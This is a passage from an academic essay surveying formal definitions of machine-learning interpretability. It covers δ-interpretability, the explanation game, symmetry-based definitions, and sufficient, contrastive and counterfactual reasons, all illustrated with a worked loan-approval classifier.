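The definition also leaves the task open. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples, a semiconductor engineer read a list of at most four rules about a production line, noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95. The rules were useful, but δ here measures how well the factory ran, not how well the engineer understood a model. The general definition doesn't require the procedure to explain a complex model at all. For the refused applicant, the relevant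 error is disagreement with κ, as in the calculation above.

Dhurandhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the target model need not be a person, because a person's complexity may be hard to characterise. However, a program can use information that a person cannot. Their procedures give the target model a complex model's confidence in each training case, so that it can weight the cases accordingly. A regression program can use thousands of these numbers, but a loan officer would learn almost nothing from reading them.

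The target model can itself be unreadable. In one of their examples, the target is a deep network and the procedure is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network of the same size. δ was 1.27 because the target became less accurate. A second number, γ, compares the target's loss of accuracy on altered inputs before and after the procedure. It was 0.8, so the network had become slightly more robust. Even excellent values of δ and γ would have shown only that one network had learned from another.

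The best defence of stand-ins is that people can read some classes of model directly, so an improvement within such a class also helps people. But choosing a suitable class H then depends on simulatability again. In another example, the target was a linear model that predicted healthcare costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. A procedure added 19 finer diagnostic categories, and the error fell from 103.64% of the average cost to 95.83%, giving a δ of 0.925. Adding variables enlarges the hypothesis class, which the definition forbids. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that experts could still understand 19 more variables. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about people that δ was supposed to make unnecessary.

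### The explanation game

The user in Watson and Floridi's explanation game is an idealised person, Alice, who wants to know why a classifier gave a certain output. Bob, who can query the classifier as often as he likes, tries to help her. Alice first tells him what outcome she expected instead and what level of detail she wants, such as edges and curves rather than pixels. She also tells him what she might do with the answer, what she currently believes and how much she values each result. Bob fits a simple model g to the classifier in those terms. Alice asks what g would predict if the inputs were different and uses the answers to form her own model h.

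The game gives each explanation three scores. Accuracy depends on how often g disagrees with the classifier, and simplicity on how often h disagrees with g. Relevance is the expected value to Alice of her best course of action once she has heard the explanation. Because simplicity doesn't depend on the number of rules, a list of fifty rules is simpler for Alice than a list of two if she can predict everything the longer list predicts but gets the shorter one wrong.

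Suppose Bob offers the refused applicant the rule "approve if debt is low or there is a guarantor", which is wrong only on (0,1,0). Alice remembers only the part about the guarantor. Her version differs from Bob's on (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), so her simplicity error is 1/4. But it differs from κ only on (1,1,0), because forgetting the part about debt corrected Bob's mistake on (0,1,0). The simplicity score measures Alice's grasp of the explanation rather than of the classifier. Her error about κ is at most Bob's error plus her error about Bob's rule.

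Relevance can distinguish between explanations that tie on the other two scores. Consider only the refused applicant and the three applicants who differ from (1,0,0) in one feature. The rules "approve only if there is a guarantor" and "approve only if debt is low" are each wrong on one of these four. Alice can understand either rule. If she could pay off her debt but knows nobody who would guarantee the loan, only the rule about debt helps her get it. LIME would rate the two rules equally because its objective does not include what the user wants.

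Under certain conditions, Alice and Bob almost surely arrive at a set of explanations that they cannot improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Both must choose their models from classes of finite VC dimension, every what-if question must have a determinate answer, and Alice must be perfectly rational and update her beliefs by Bayes' theorem, as few loan applicants do. The paper that introduces the game defends these conditions on the grounds that idealisations are normal in science and that "Alice" can be a team of people and software. But if software forms h, a good simplicity score no longer shows that any person has understood g. δ-interpretability has the same problem with its stand-ins.

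### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the verbal definition that a model is interpretable if a user can predict its output. Their formal version has three ingredients, which are the classifier κ, a translation τ that puts inputs and outputs into the user's own terms, and the set of mental models that the user is able to form. There are then two ways to get from an input x to an answer in the user's terms:

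1. Run κ on x and translate the resulting class.
2. Translate x and let the user's mental model h predict the class.

The classifier has *inference equivariance* for this user if at least one of the user's mental models makes the two routes agree on every input:

h(τ(x)) = τ(κ(x)) for all x

Take a user who thinks in weighted sums. For the applicant (1,0,0), κ outputs 0, which translates as "refuse". By the other route, the user reads "steady income, high debt, no guarantor", counts one point and also predicts "refuse". The two routes agree on the other seven applicants as well, because the lender approves exactly those for whom

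x1 + x2 + 2x3 ≥ 2

A user limited to one-feature rules has no such mental model, because the refusal of (1,0,0) depends on both debt and the guarantor. This user's best option is the guarantor rule, for which the routes agree on seven of the eight applicants. κ would count as partially interpretable for this user under an earlier form of the theory, given in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025).

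They also point out that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user. Suppose τ runs κ without the user's knowledge and describes each applicant as "creditworthy" or "not creditworthy". The user of one-feature rules can predict every decision by predicting approval whenever the description is "creditworthy", without knowing anything about income, debt or guarantors.

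### Why prediction is not enough

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user's ability to predict the output is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They see three problems with inference equivariance and address each with another symmetry. They define a symmetry as a transformation that preserves structure.

One difficulty is that somebody has to check every input. The lender has eight possible applicants, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. (That is about 10³⁰, which is far fewer than the atoms in the observable universe, despite what the paper says, but still far too many to check.) *Information invariance* therefore requires a compressed version Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols,

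I(Y; X | Z) = 0

which means that once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. Z must also have much lower entropy than X, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. In the lender's case, Z could consist of the answers to two questions, "Are income and debt both in order?" and "Is there a guarantor?" The table of decisions shrinks from eight rows to four and, if all applicants are equally likely, the entropy falls from 3 bits to about 1.8. Barbiero and colleagues had already proved that a complete check can avoid exponential cost only if a compression of this kind exists and the translation is sound.

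Information invariance alone is too easy to satisfy, because Z could be the lender's decision itself. The table would then have two rows and anybody could check it, but all the difficulty would be in getting from X to Z.

This makes the choice of translation a more pressing difficulty. *Concept-closure invariance* requires a translation to preserve concepts. A concept here is a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The first set contains every sentence that is true of all the objects, and the second contains every object that all the sentences are true of. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same things, but translating it as "un" is not. For the lender, translating x1 = 1 as "steady income" is sound only if the lender and the applicant would apply those words to the same people. If a freelancer considers her income steady but the lender records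 x1 = 0, she will add up her points correctly and still predict the wrong decision.

The same requirement excludes the secret translation, unless the five approved applicants are exactly the ones the user already calls creditworthy. It also excludes the small decision tree that recognises sevens from three pixels, because Barbiero and colleagues don't count single pixels as concepts.

The remaining difficulty is that a user may predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves internally. *Structural invariance* responds by requiring the model to have the structural properties of the user's mental models, such as being linear. The paper's example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is 1. Its model gives the probability of a 1 as

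σ(α(x1 + x2 − 2x1x2) + β)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are constants. A student can form only models of the type σ(w1x1 + w2x2 + b). To match the model on (0,0), the student needs b = β. To match it on (1,0) and (0,1), both weights must equal α. But on (1,1) the student's sum is then 2α + β, while the model's is β, so the student fails unless α is zero. A researcher can add the term a·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 on (1,1) and 0 everywhere else. Setting a to −2α makes the researcher's model match on all four inputs.

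The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student, even though the formula is the same. This is a good argument against the view of Gambhir and colleagues, who treat interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form when they compare it to the length of the model's description.

Structural invariance less clearly solves the problem of internal behaviour. In this framework a model is a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each output for each input. The lender's formula, scorecard and lookup table all have the same distribution, so they count as the same model, and κ suits a user of weighted sums even if the lender's computer only looks up rows. The definition could distinguish the three programs if the concepts included their intermediate results. Otherwise it covers only input-output behaviour, though with good safeguards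 on how the user describes the inputs.

### From a definition to a design

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a method for building models. Their *bounded formal user* has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how far each concept applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. They propose three premises for such a user.

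*Concept alignment* requires the model's scores to move in the same direction as the user's. If the user thinks enlarging an apple in a picture increases its size, the model's score for "size" must also go up, though not necessarily by the same amount. *Concept-prediction dependency* requires the output to stay the same whenever all the shared concepts stay the same. If the applicant's vocabulary covered income and debt but not guarantors, κ would fail this requirement, because (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) would look identical to the applicant but receive different decisions.

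*Hypothesis space alignment* requires the model to combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. The paper expresses this through transformations that leave the right functions unchanged. For a user who reasons linearly, the test is whether averaging the function's values at equal distances d on either side of a point c gives back its value at c:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + d) + f(c − d)]

The function f(c) = c passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the average is c² + d².

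The main addition to the earlier theory is a number for each premise that is zero when the premise holds and positive when it doesn't. Developers can add these numbers to the training error as penalties, much as Rudin adds a penalty for size, but the trained model may still violate the premises. To guarantee the premises for every input, they can instead choose an architecture in which the numbers are always zero.

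Researchers can also use the numbers to audit existing models. Barbiero and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with its answers. They then measured how much the predictions depended on something other than that reasoning, and got scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, three models that process both images and text had to judge which of two pictures was redder. They made many mistakes, and two of them could change their answer when the pictures swapped places.

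Their most ambitious claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. The evidence comes from small language models that predict the next word or word fragment from 623 concepts. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of an ordinary model. Adding a *residual*, a component that can use information outside the concepts, closed most of the gap. But when the researchers switched off the residual in their best model, its perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concepts-only model.

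In the lender's case, an interpretable design for the user of one-feature rules would be the guarantor rule plus a residual that approves (1,1,0). The combination gets all eight decisions right, and anyone can still extract the guarantor rule from it. But a user who knows only that rule will wrongly expect a refusal for (1,1,0). The experiment therefore shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable part, which is weaker than showing that the trade-off disappears.

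### Who describes the user?

Murphy, whose probabilistic approach Barbiero and colleagues otherwise follow, objects that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". On this view, interpretability depends on the user and the task, so researchers can only keep adding to lists of desirable properties. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user, so one definition can apply to everyone if it includes the user as a variable.

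This reply succeeds against the argument from users. "Divisible by n" is a good mathematical definition, even though 12 is divisible by 3 and not by 5. The reply is less convincing as a claim to have found the universal definition, because the group's list went from four symmetries in January 2026 to three in June, and Barbiero and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the three are exhaustive. They also let other researchers start from other premises, which they compare to changing Euclid's postulates to get different geometries, and Murphy could accept most of that.

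A more serious problem is that nobody can write down a person's mental models the way they can write down a value for n. Barbiero and colleagues assume that the user's structural properties are given. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), which also treats concepts as the building blocks of mental models, warns that two users may understand the same concept differently and a third may not know it at all. Its theory therefore includes psychological, experiential and social factors. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. It doesn't offer this as a measurement scale, because what counts as meaningful depends on the observer's task and background knowledge.

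A researcher could try to find out a user's mental models by testing the user. If an applicant predicts all eight of the lender's decisions correctly, that is some evidence that they think in weighted sums, but they may equally have memorised the table. Distinguishing these possibilities would take further cases, perhaps with a fourth feature, and so would require the kind of experiment on users' predictions that a formal definition might have seemed to replace. Users' mental models can also change through learning. The student in the XOR example could be taught the researcher's extra term in an afternoon, and the same model would then be interpretable to that student. Such a lesson cannot count as a success under δ-interpretability, because the definition requires the hypothesis class to stay fixed.

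Barbiero and colleagues deal with this by leaving the choice of premises to studies of users. They hold that checking a model against the chosen premises is a calculation that needs no users. This division is sensible, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the premises. A lender could assume that its applicants think in weighted sums, then prove that its scorecard is interpretable for them without asking any of them.

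## Explanation as a set of features that settles the output

Under some definitions, a set of features is an explanation if the values of those features determine the output, whatever values the other features have. These definitions don't mention a user, so checking whether a set qualifies requires only the classifier κ, not assumptions about how users such as loan applicants think.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

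Let v be an instance, such as the refused applicant (1,0,0), and let c be the class that κ gives it. A set of features S is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if

κ(x) = c for every input x that has the same values as v on S

Only two possible applicants have high debt and no guarantor, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and the lender refuses both. The set {x2, x3} is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal. The lack of a guarantor isn't enough on its own, because the lender approves (1,1,0).

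A set of features C is a *contrastive reason* if changing the features in C, and no others, can change the class:

κ(x) ≠ c for some input x that has the same values as v outside C

For the refused applicant, {x2} is a contrastive reason, because lowering the debt turns (1,0,0) into (1,1,0), which the lender approves. So is {x3}, because the lender also approves (1,0,1). But {x1} is not, since the lender would also refuse (0,0,0).

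A sufficient reason explains why the lender refused the applicant, and it guarantees refusal for every combination of values the other features could take. A contrastive reason explains why the lender didn't approve the applicant, but it guarantees only that some new combination of values for its own features would lead to approval. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value to try. If the lender recorded debt in pounds, {debt} would be a contrastive reason as long as some other amount led to approval, and the applicant still wouldn't know which amount.

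The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so the definition also needs a condition on size. A sufficient reason is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is *smallest*, a stricter condition, if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. For example, the applicant (1,1,1) has a steady income, low debt and a guarantor. The set {x1, x2} is subset-minimal because it guarantees approval and neither feature does so alone. It is not smallest, because {x3} also guarantees approval. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study both conditions and note the common assumption that smaller explanations are more meaningful.

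### From prime implicants to reasons

The idea comes from logic. An *implicant* of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and a *prime* implicant is one with no superfluous condition. "The lender refuses" has two prime implicants, "no steady income and no guarantor" and "high debt and no guarantor". The minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are the prime implicants that are true of the instance. Only the one about debt is true of applicant (1,0,0) and only the one about income is true of applicant (0,1,0), so the lender refuses them for different reasons.

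In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) explained classifiers' decisions using prime implicants, which AI researchers had long used to diagnose faulty devices. They called the results PI-explanations. One of their classifiers guessed the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. They converted it into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart, which had 630 nodes and gave the same answer as the classifier for every voting record. For one Republican congressman, the diagram yielded 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each contained nine votes. All 30 are correct, and the definition provides no way to choose among them.

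Converting a classifier into a diagram can take exponential space. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, instead described the classifier to a general-purpose constraint solver. They called the results abductive explanations, after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. They trained four neural networks on the same voting data, and their explanations for the same congressman needed only three to five votes. They suggested that the networks might generalise better than the earlier classifier. Short reasons alone don't show this, because a classifier that labels everyone a Republican has the shortest possible sufficient reason, the empty set. Each of the four networks also had a different reason, which shows that a sufficient reason describes a particular classifier and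 not the congressman's politics.

The three names refer to the same thing, as *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) points out. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) adopted the name *sufficient reason* and built a larger vocabulary around the idea. It defines the *complete reason* for a decision as all the minimal sufficient reasons joined with "or". For the applicant (1,1,1), the complete reason is "steady income and low debt, or a guarantor". A feature value is *necessary* if it occurs in every minimal sufficient reason, and changing one necessary value always changes the decision. Both high debt and the lack of a guarantor are necessary for the refusal of (1,0,0).

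Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single minimal sufficient reason. The lender refused (1,0,0) *because* of high debt and no guarantor, but the approval of (1,1,1) has two such reasons, so it has no "because" statement. Darwiche and Hirth also define statements of the form "even if ... because". For example, the lender would refuse (0,0,0) even if that applicant had a steady income, because of the high debt and missing guarantor. This meets their definition, since a steady income turns (0,0,0) into (1,0,0), which the lender refused for the same reasons.

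However, the definition makes a very similar sentence false. Suppose we tell applicant (1,0,0) that the lender would have refused even without the steady income, because of the debt and the missing guarantor. Those two facts would still guarantee the refusal, but without a steady income {x1, x3} would also be a sufficient reason, so the debt and the missing guarantor would no longer be the complete reason. Most people would still accept the sentence, so the definition of "because" is stricter than ordinary usage.

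Darwiche and Hirth also show that the reasons for a fair decision can reveal an unfair classifier. Suppose the law forbids lenders to consider guarantors. The approval of (1,1,1) is fair, because the lender would approve this applicant with or without a guarantor. But {x3} is a minimal sufficient reason for the approval, which means that the lender approves everyone with a guarantor and refuses some applicants without one. Any refused applicant, such as (1,0,0), would therefore be approved with a guarantor.

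### Dropping features one at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. At each step, a solver looks for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different class. If it finds none, the feature is unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise, the feature goes back in.

For the refused applicant, the steps are:

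1. Drop income. The solver looks for an approved applicant with high debt and no guarantor and finds none, so income stays out.
2. Drop debt. The solver looks for an approved applicant with no guarantor and finds (1,1,0), so debt goes back in.
3. Drop the guarantor. The solver looks for an approved applicant with high debt and finds (1,0,1), so the guarantor goes back in.

The program tests each feature once and returns {x2, x3}. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason can't make it insufficient. If a set without debt fails the test, it will still fail after the program drops other features, so the program doesn't need to try removing debt again. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) relies on the same property to explain how a program classifies documents in a citation network.

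How hard each question is depends on the classifier. For the lender's scorecard, it takes only arithmetic. An applicant with high debt and no guarantor can get at most one of the two points needed for approval, so {x2, x3} is sufficient. Cavalcante and Rocha's classifier also adds up weighted features, so they can use the same kind of worst-case sum. In the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues studied, each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The solver represents this choice with a yes-or-no variable for each unit. It then searches for values that satisfy all the units' equations, match the fixed features and lead to a different class.

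For neural networks with one hidden layer of up to 20 units, trained on datasets with 9 to 32 features, the solver usually needed less than a second per explanation. But the minimal sufficient reasons contained 60.5% of the features on average. Smallest reasons averaged 52.6%, though the program ran out of time on three of the twelve datasets. For pictures of handwritten digits, a minimal sufficient reason contained on average about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%) and took nearly a minute to find. The program found no smallest reason for any picture within an hour.

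The explanation also depends on the order in which the program tries features. For the applicant (1,1,1), trying income first leads to {x3}, while trying the guarantor first leads to {x1, x2}. For the digits, the program worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it tended to drop the top of the picture and keep the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues conceded that such a result, though logically correct, gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Trying the pixels far from the centre first gave better-looking explanations, but what the user sees then depends partly on a preference about what looks reasonable, which is not part of the definition.

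### How each kind of reason determines the other

The minimal reasons for three of the lender's decisions are as follows.

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {x2, x3} | {x2}, {x3} |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | {x3}, {x1, x2} |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {x1, x2}, {x3} | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |

A *hitting set* of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if every member is needed. In the row for (1,0,0), the only minimal set that hits both {x2} and {x3} is {x2, x3}, and the minimal sets that hit {x2, x3} are {x2} and {x3}. The same pattern holds in the other rows. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for every classifier and every instance, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal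 hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

They derived this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults, but there is also a short direct argument. Suppose a sufficient reason S and a contrastive reason C had no feature in common. Then changing only the features in C could change the class while every feature in S stayed fixed. This is impossible because S is sufficient, so S must hit C. Conversely, if S hits every contrastive reason, then no contrastive reason lies wholly outside S. No change outside S can therefore affect the class, so S is sufficient.

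*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature therefore occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive reason. Such a feature is *relevant* to the decision. Income is irrelevant to the refusal of applicant (1,0,0) but relevant to the refusal of applicant (0,0,0), whom the lender would approve with a steady income and low debt.

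The 2018 method for finding smallest reasons also uses hitting sets. It records each set of features whose change has altered the decision, proposes the smallest set that shares a feature with every recorded set, and calls the solver to look for a counterexample. One possible run for (1,0,0) starts by proposing the empty set, and the solver finds the approved applicant (0,1,1), who differs in all three features. The program then proposes {x1}, and the solver finds (1,1,0), who differs only in debt. It proposes {x2}, and the solver finds (1,0,1), who differs only in having a guarantor. The next proposal must contain both x2 and x3, and the solver finds no counterexample to {x2, x3}. In the worst case, the method needs exponentially many solver calls.

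### What would have changed the decision

The refused applicant may prefer a counterfactual, such as "If your debt had been low, the lender would have approved you." The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that, roughly, such a sentence is true if the lender approves in all the closest possible worlds where the debt is low. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this idea to classifiers. The worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ.

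Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this into an explanation by listing all the closest inputs with a different class. Their example uses the same function κ and input (1,0,0), but isn't about a loan. The closest approved applicants are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), so the explanation is "low debt or a guarantor". This is the rule that LIME's objective gave when it allowed two features, and it has the same exception, since the lender refuses (0,1,0) despite the low debt. The counterfactual explanation isn't wrong about (0,1,0), which is two changes away from (1,0,0) and so not among the closest inputs. But an applicant who gave up a steady job for a lump sum to pay off the debt would still be refused.

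Their alternative, a *conjunctive counterfactual*, also specifies what has to stay the same. It consists of features to change, the new values for them, and features to hold at their present values. All other features are free, and the new class is guaranteed whatever values they take. For (1,0,0), there are two:

- Get the debt down and keep the steady income, and the lender will approve you with or without a guarantor.
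- Find a guarantor, and the lender will approve you whatever your income and debt.

To compute the one about debt, the program first finds the minimal contrastive reason {x2} and the new applicant it leads to, (1,1,0). It then finds a minimal sufficient reason for approving that applicant, {x1, x2}. Removing the changed feature, x2, leaves {x1}, the feature to keep. The sufficient reason must include every changed feature, because if it left one out, that feature could go back to its old value and the applicant would still be approved, so the original change would not have been minimal.

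The features to change are always a minimal contrastive reason, so only the list of features to keep adds new information. Whether that list is useful depends on its length. Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The classifiers were small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. For the tree ensembles, the method always finished, taking about two seconds on average. Listing all the closest inputs hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases, and the completed lists contained up to 17,697 inputs.

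At least half of the counterfactuals required changing only one feature, and the average was about two for both types of classifier. Compared with each of three popular programs that look for a single input with a different class, the method needed the same number of changes or fewer in at least 80% of cases, to the nearest percentage point. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against treating this as a general ranking, because one of the programs was faster on tree ensembles and another was designed to minimise a different measure of distance.

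The guarantees were much better for trees than for networks. On average, 58% of the features were free in the tree ensembles but only 17% in the networks, where the person had to hold about 21 features fixed. In 22% of cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered a single input. Choosing a new input further from the boundary between classes reduced that share to 12%. An applicant who hears "change one thing and keep these twenty-one the same" has a correct guarantee but may struggle to use it, since paying off a debt normally changes a person's savings too.

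### Causes and explanations

The two minimal contrastive reasons for the refusal are also its two causes under the account by Halpern and Pearl that Miller recommends. In a later version of the account, one may hold certain other facts fixed when testing whether an event was an *actual cause* of the outcome. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that actual causes and minimal contrastive reasons are always the same if the features feed directly into the output and don't affect each other.

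Halpern also distinguishes causes from explanations. An explanation is relative to a set of *contexts*, the situations that a person considers possible. A set of features explains the outcome if fixing the features at their actual values produces it in every context, and no smaller set would do. The set must also include part of a cause in every context where the features have those values and the outcome occurs, and there must be at least one such context. Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition did not require the features to produce the outcome in every context.

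Kelly and Chockler also prove that when the contexts are all possible inputs, the result is the same as a minimal sufficient reason. But the contexts can be narrower. Suppose the refused applicant already knows that she has no guarantor. Her contexts are then the four applicants without one, and the lender refuses both of those who have high debt. "Your debt is too high" is therefore a complete explanation for her, even though {x2} is not a sufficient reason. An advantage of the causal definition is that it explains why people can reasonably give one cause and leave out what the listener knows.

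The choice of contexts matters even more for images. Kelly and Chockler use a definition with only one context, an image with every pixel masked, for example painted black. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original class when unmasked. Their program, ReX, found explanations averaging about 2,200 pixels, or 4% of an image, and took about six seconds per image to compute all its types of explanation for ResNet50, a standard network.

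These small sets don't guarantee much. In one example, a set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to classify a photograph as a ladybug. Unmasking at most 20 more pixels changed the class to "newt", and unmasking the whole photograph changed it back. In another example, the network was 60% confident that a photograph showed a washbasin, but only 4% confident when given the explanation alone. Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for sets that reproduce the original confidence, and these took up about 53% of an image on average.

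They argue that logical explanations are practical only for linear models and for monotonic models, whose output never falls when an input rises, and that causal explanations have all the same formal properties without this restriction. This overstates the case for the causal approach. The proof of equivalence applies when the contexts are all possible inputs, whereas ReX approximates explanations by testing particular masked images. And Ignatiev and colleagues computed logical explanations for networks and tree ensembles that need not be linear or monotonic, though their networks had at most 784 inputs. For large image classifiers, existing methods can find a small set of pixels with a weak guarantee, but nobody can yet compute an explanation with a strong one.

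### Guarantees over impossible inputs

The strongest objection to sufficient reasons is that they have to hold even for inputs that will never occur. A sufficient reason for classifying a picture as a seven has to work for every possible colouring of the other pixels. Almost all of those colourings look like static, and no one will ask the network to classify them, yet any one of them can force an extra pixel into the explanation. Tabular data has the same problem, because a sufficient reason has to cover unrealistic cases such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. In the 2026 experiments on neural networks, minimal sufficient reasons contained 19.7 features on average, from datasets that averaged 27 features.

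Bassan and colleagues report that researchers often criticise such explanations as too large or uninformative. They add that the global version is stricter. A global sufficient reason is a single set of features that is sufficient for every input, so it can leave out only features that never affect the output. For the lender's classifier, it contains all three features the lender asks about.

One reply is to exclude impossible inputs. Suppose nobody will act as guarantor for a person with high debt. Then (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) can't occur, and the lender refuses every possible applicant with high debt. The minimal sufficient reason for refusing (1,0,0) shrinks from {x2, x3} to {x2}. {x3} is also no longer a contrastive reason, which spares the applicant a useless search for a guarantor.

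Such a *domain constraint* helps only if it is true. Somebody has to know it, or a program has to extract it from data, as in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022). But a combination that is missing from the data may just be rare. If even one applicant with high debt has a guarantor, the lender will approve the application, which means {x2} was never a sufficient reason.

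### Reasons that probably hold

The other reply is to accept a reason that holds most of the time. Bassan and colleagues define a *δ-sufficient reason* as a set S for which

Pr( κ(z) = κ(v) | z has the same values as v on S ) ≥ δ

Here z is a random input from some distribution. In words, if we fix the features in S and draw the others at random, the class stays the same with probability at least δ. With δ = 1 and a distribution that gives every input some chance, this is the original definition. Ribeiro and colleagues' later method, Anchors, looks for reasons of this kind. Chockler and Halpern likewise allow partial causal explanations, which meet their conditions with high probability. (When Kelly and Chockler call an explanation "δ-sufficient", however, δ refers to the network's confidence and not to this probability.)

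If all eight applicants are equally likely, the probabilities for the refusal of (1,0,0) are as follows.

| Features fixed | Applicants with those values | Refusals among them | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x2 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

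If δ is 0.7, the lack of a guarantor is now enough to explain the refusal. But fixing x1 as well lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, so adding a feature can turn an explanation into a non-explanation. This happens because the applicant's steady income counts in favour of approval. When income varies, the lender refuses some of the random applicants because they have no steady income, and fixing x1 removes those refusals.

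The probability is therefore *non-monotonic*, meaning that it can go down as well as up when the set grows. As a result, dropping one feature at a time can return a set that isn't minimal. With δ = 0.7, suppose the program tries dropping debt, then the guarantor, then income. Without debt, the probability is 1/2, so the program keeps debt. It keeps the guarantor for the same reason. Without income, the probability is 1, so it drops income. The program returns {x2, x3}, but this isn't minimal, because {x3} alone reaches 3/4. Debt became unnecessary once income was dropped, but the program had already tested it. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees.

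Non-monotonicity also makes the explanation harder to interpret. The applicant hears that three in four applicants without a guarantor are refused. But she knows she has a steady income, and only half of the applicants with a steady income and no guarantor are refused. The 3/4 is the correct average for all applicants without guarantors, but it isn't her chance of refusal if only her debt were unknown.

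Bassan and colleagues found that the problem disappears in the global version, which averages the probability of keeping the class over all instances. For the lender's classifier, fixing x3 gives an average of 13/16, and fixing x1 and x3 gives 7/8. Adding a feature can still lower the probability for some applicants, but the gains for others outweigh the losses. The global version is of little use to the refused applicant, because her probability still falls.

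The probabilities also depend on the distribution. Suppose nine in ten applicants have a steady income, nine in ten have low debt, and the three features are independent. Then the lender approves 81% of applicants without a guarantor, and fixing x3 preserves the refusal with a probability of only 0.19. The classifier and the applicant have not changed, but "no guarantor" has gone from a fairly good explanation to a bad one. Using a sample of real applicants avoids impossible cases, such as four-year-olds with mortgages, but it makes the explanation partly about who applies for loans, whereas an ordinary sufficient reason is about the lender's rule alone.

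### The same table, the same reasons

All of these definitions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs and, in some cases, on a set of contexts or a distribution. The lender's formula, scorecard and lookup table have the same eight-row truth table, so they have the same sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons, counterfactuals and δ-sufficient reasons for every applicant. A solver may need a description of the program, and may run faster with one description than with another. But each query has the same answer for all three programs, so dropping features in the same order always produces the same set.

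Shih and colleagues intended this, since they define a classifier's decision function so that it describes behaviour "independently of how the classifier is implemented". This is an advantage for the refused applicant, because {x2, x3} would still be a correct answer if the lender replaced the scorecard with the lookup table. But it is a limitation for an engineer who wants to know how the program reached the refusal, because the answer is the same for both.

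## Interpretability as the cost of computing an explanation

A computer may need much longer to find a sufficient reason from one program than from another, even when both compute the same function. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this difference to define interpretability. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if standard questions about its outputs are computationally easier to answer. They wanted to know whether theorems would support common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

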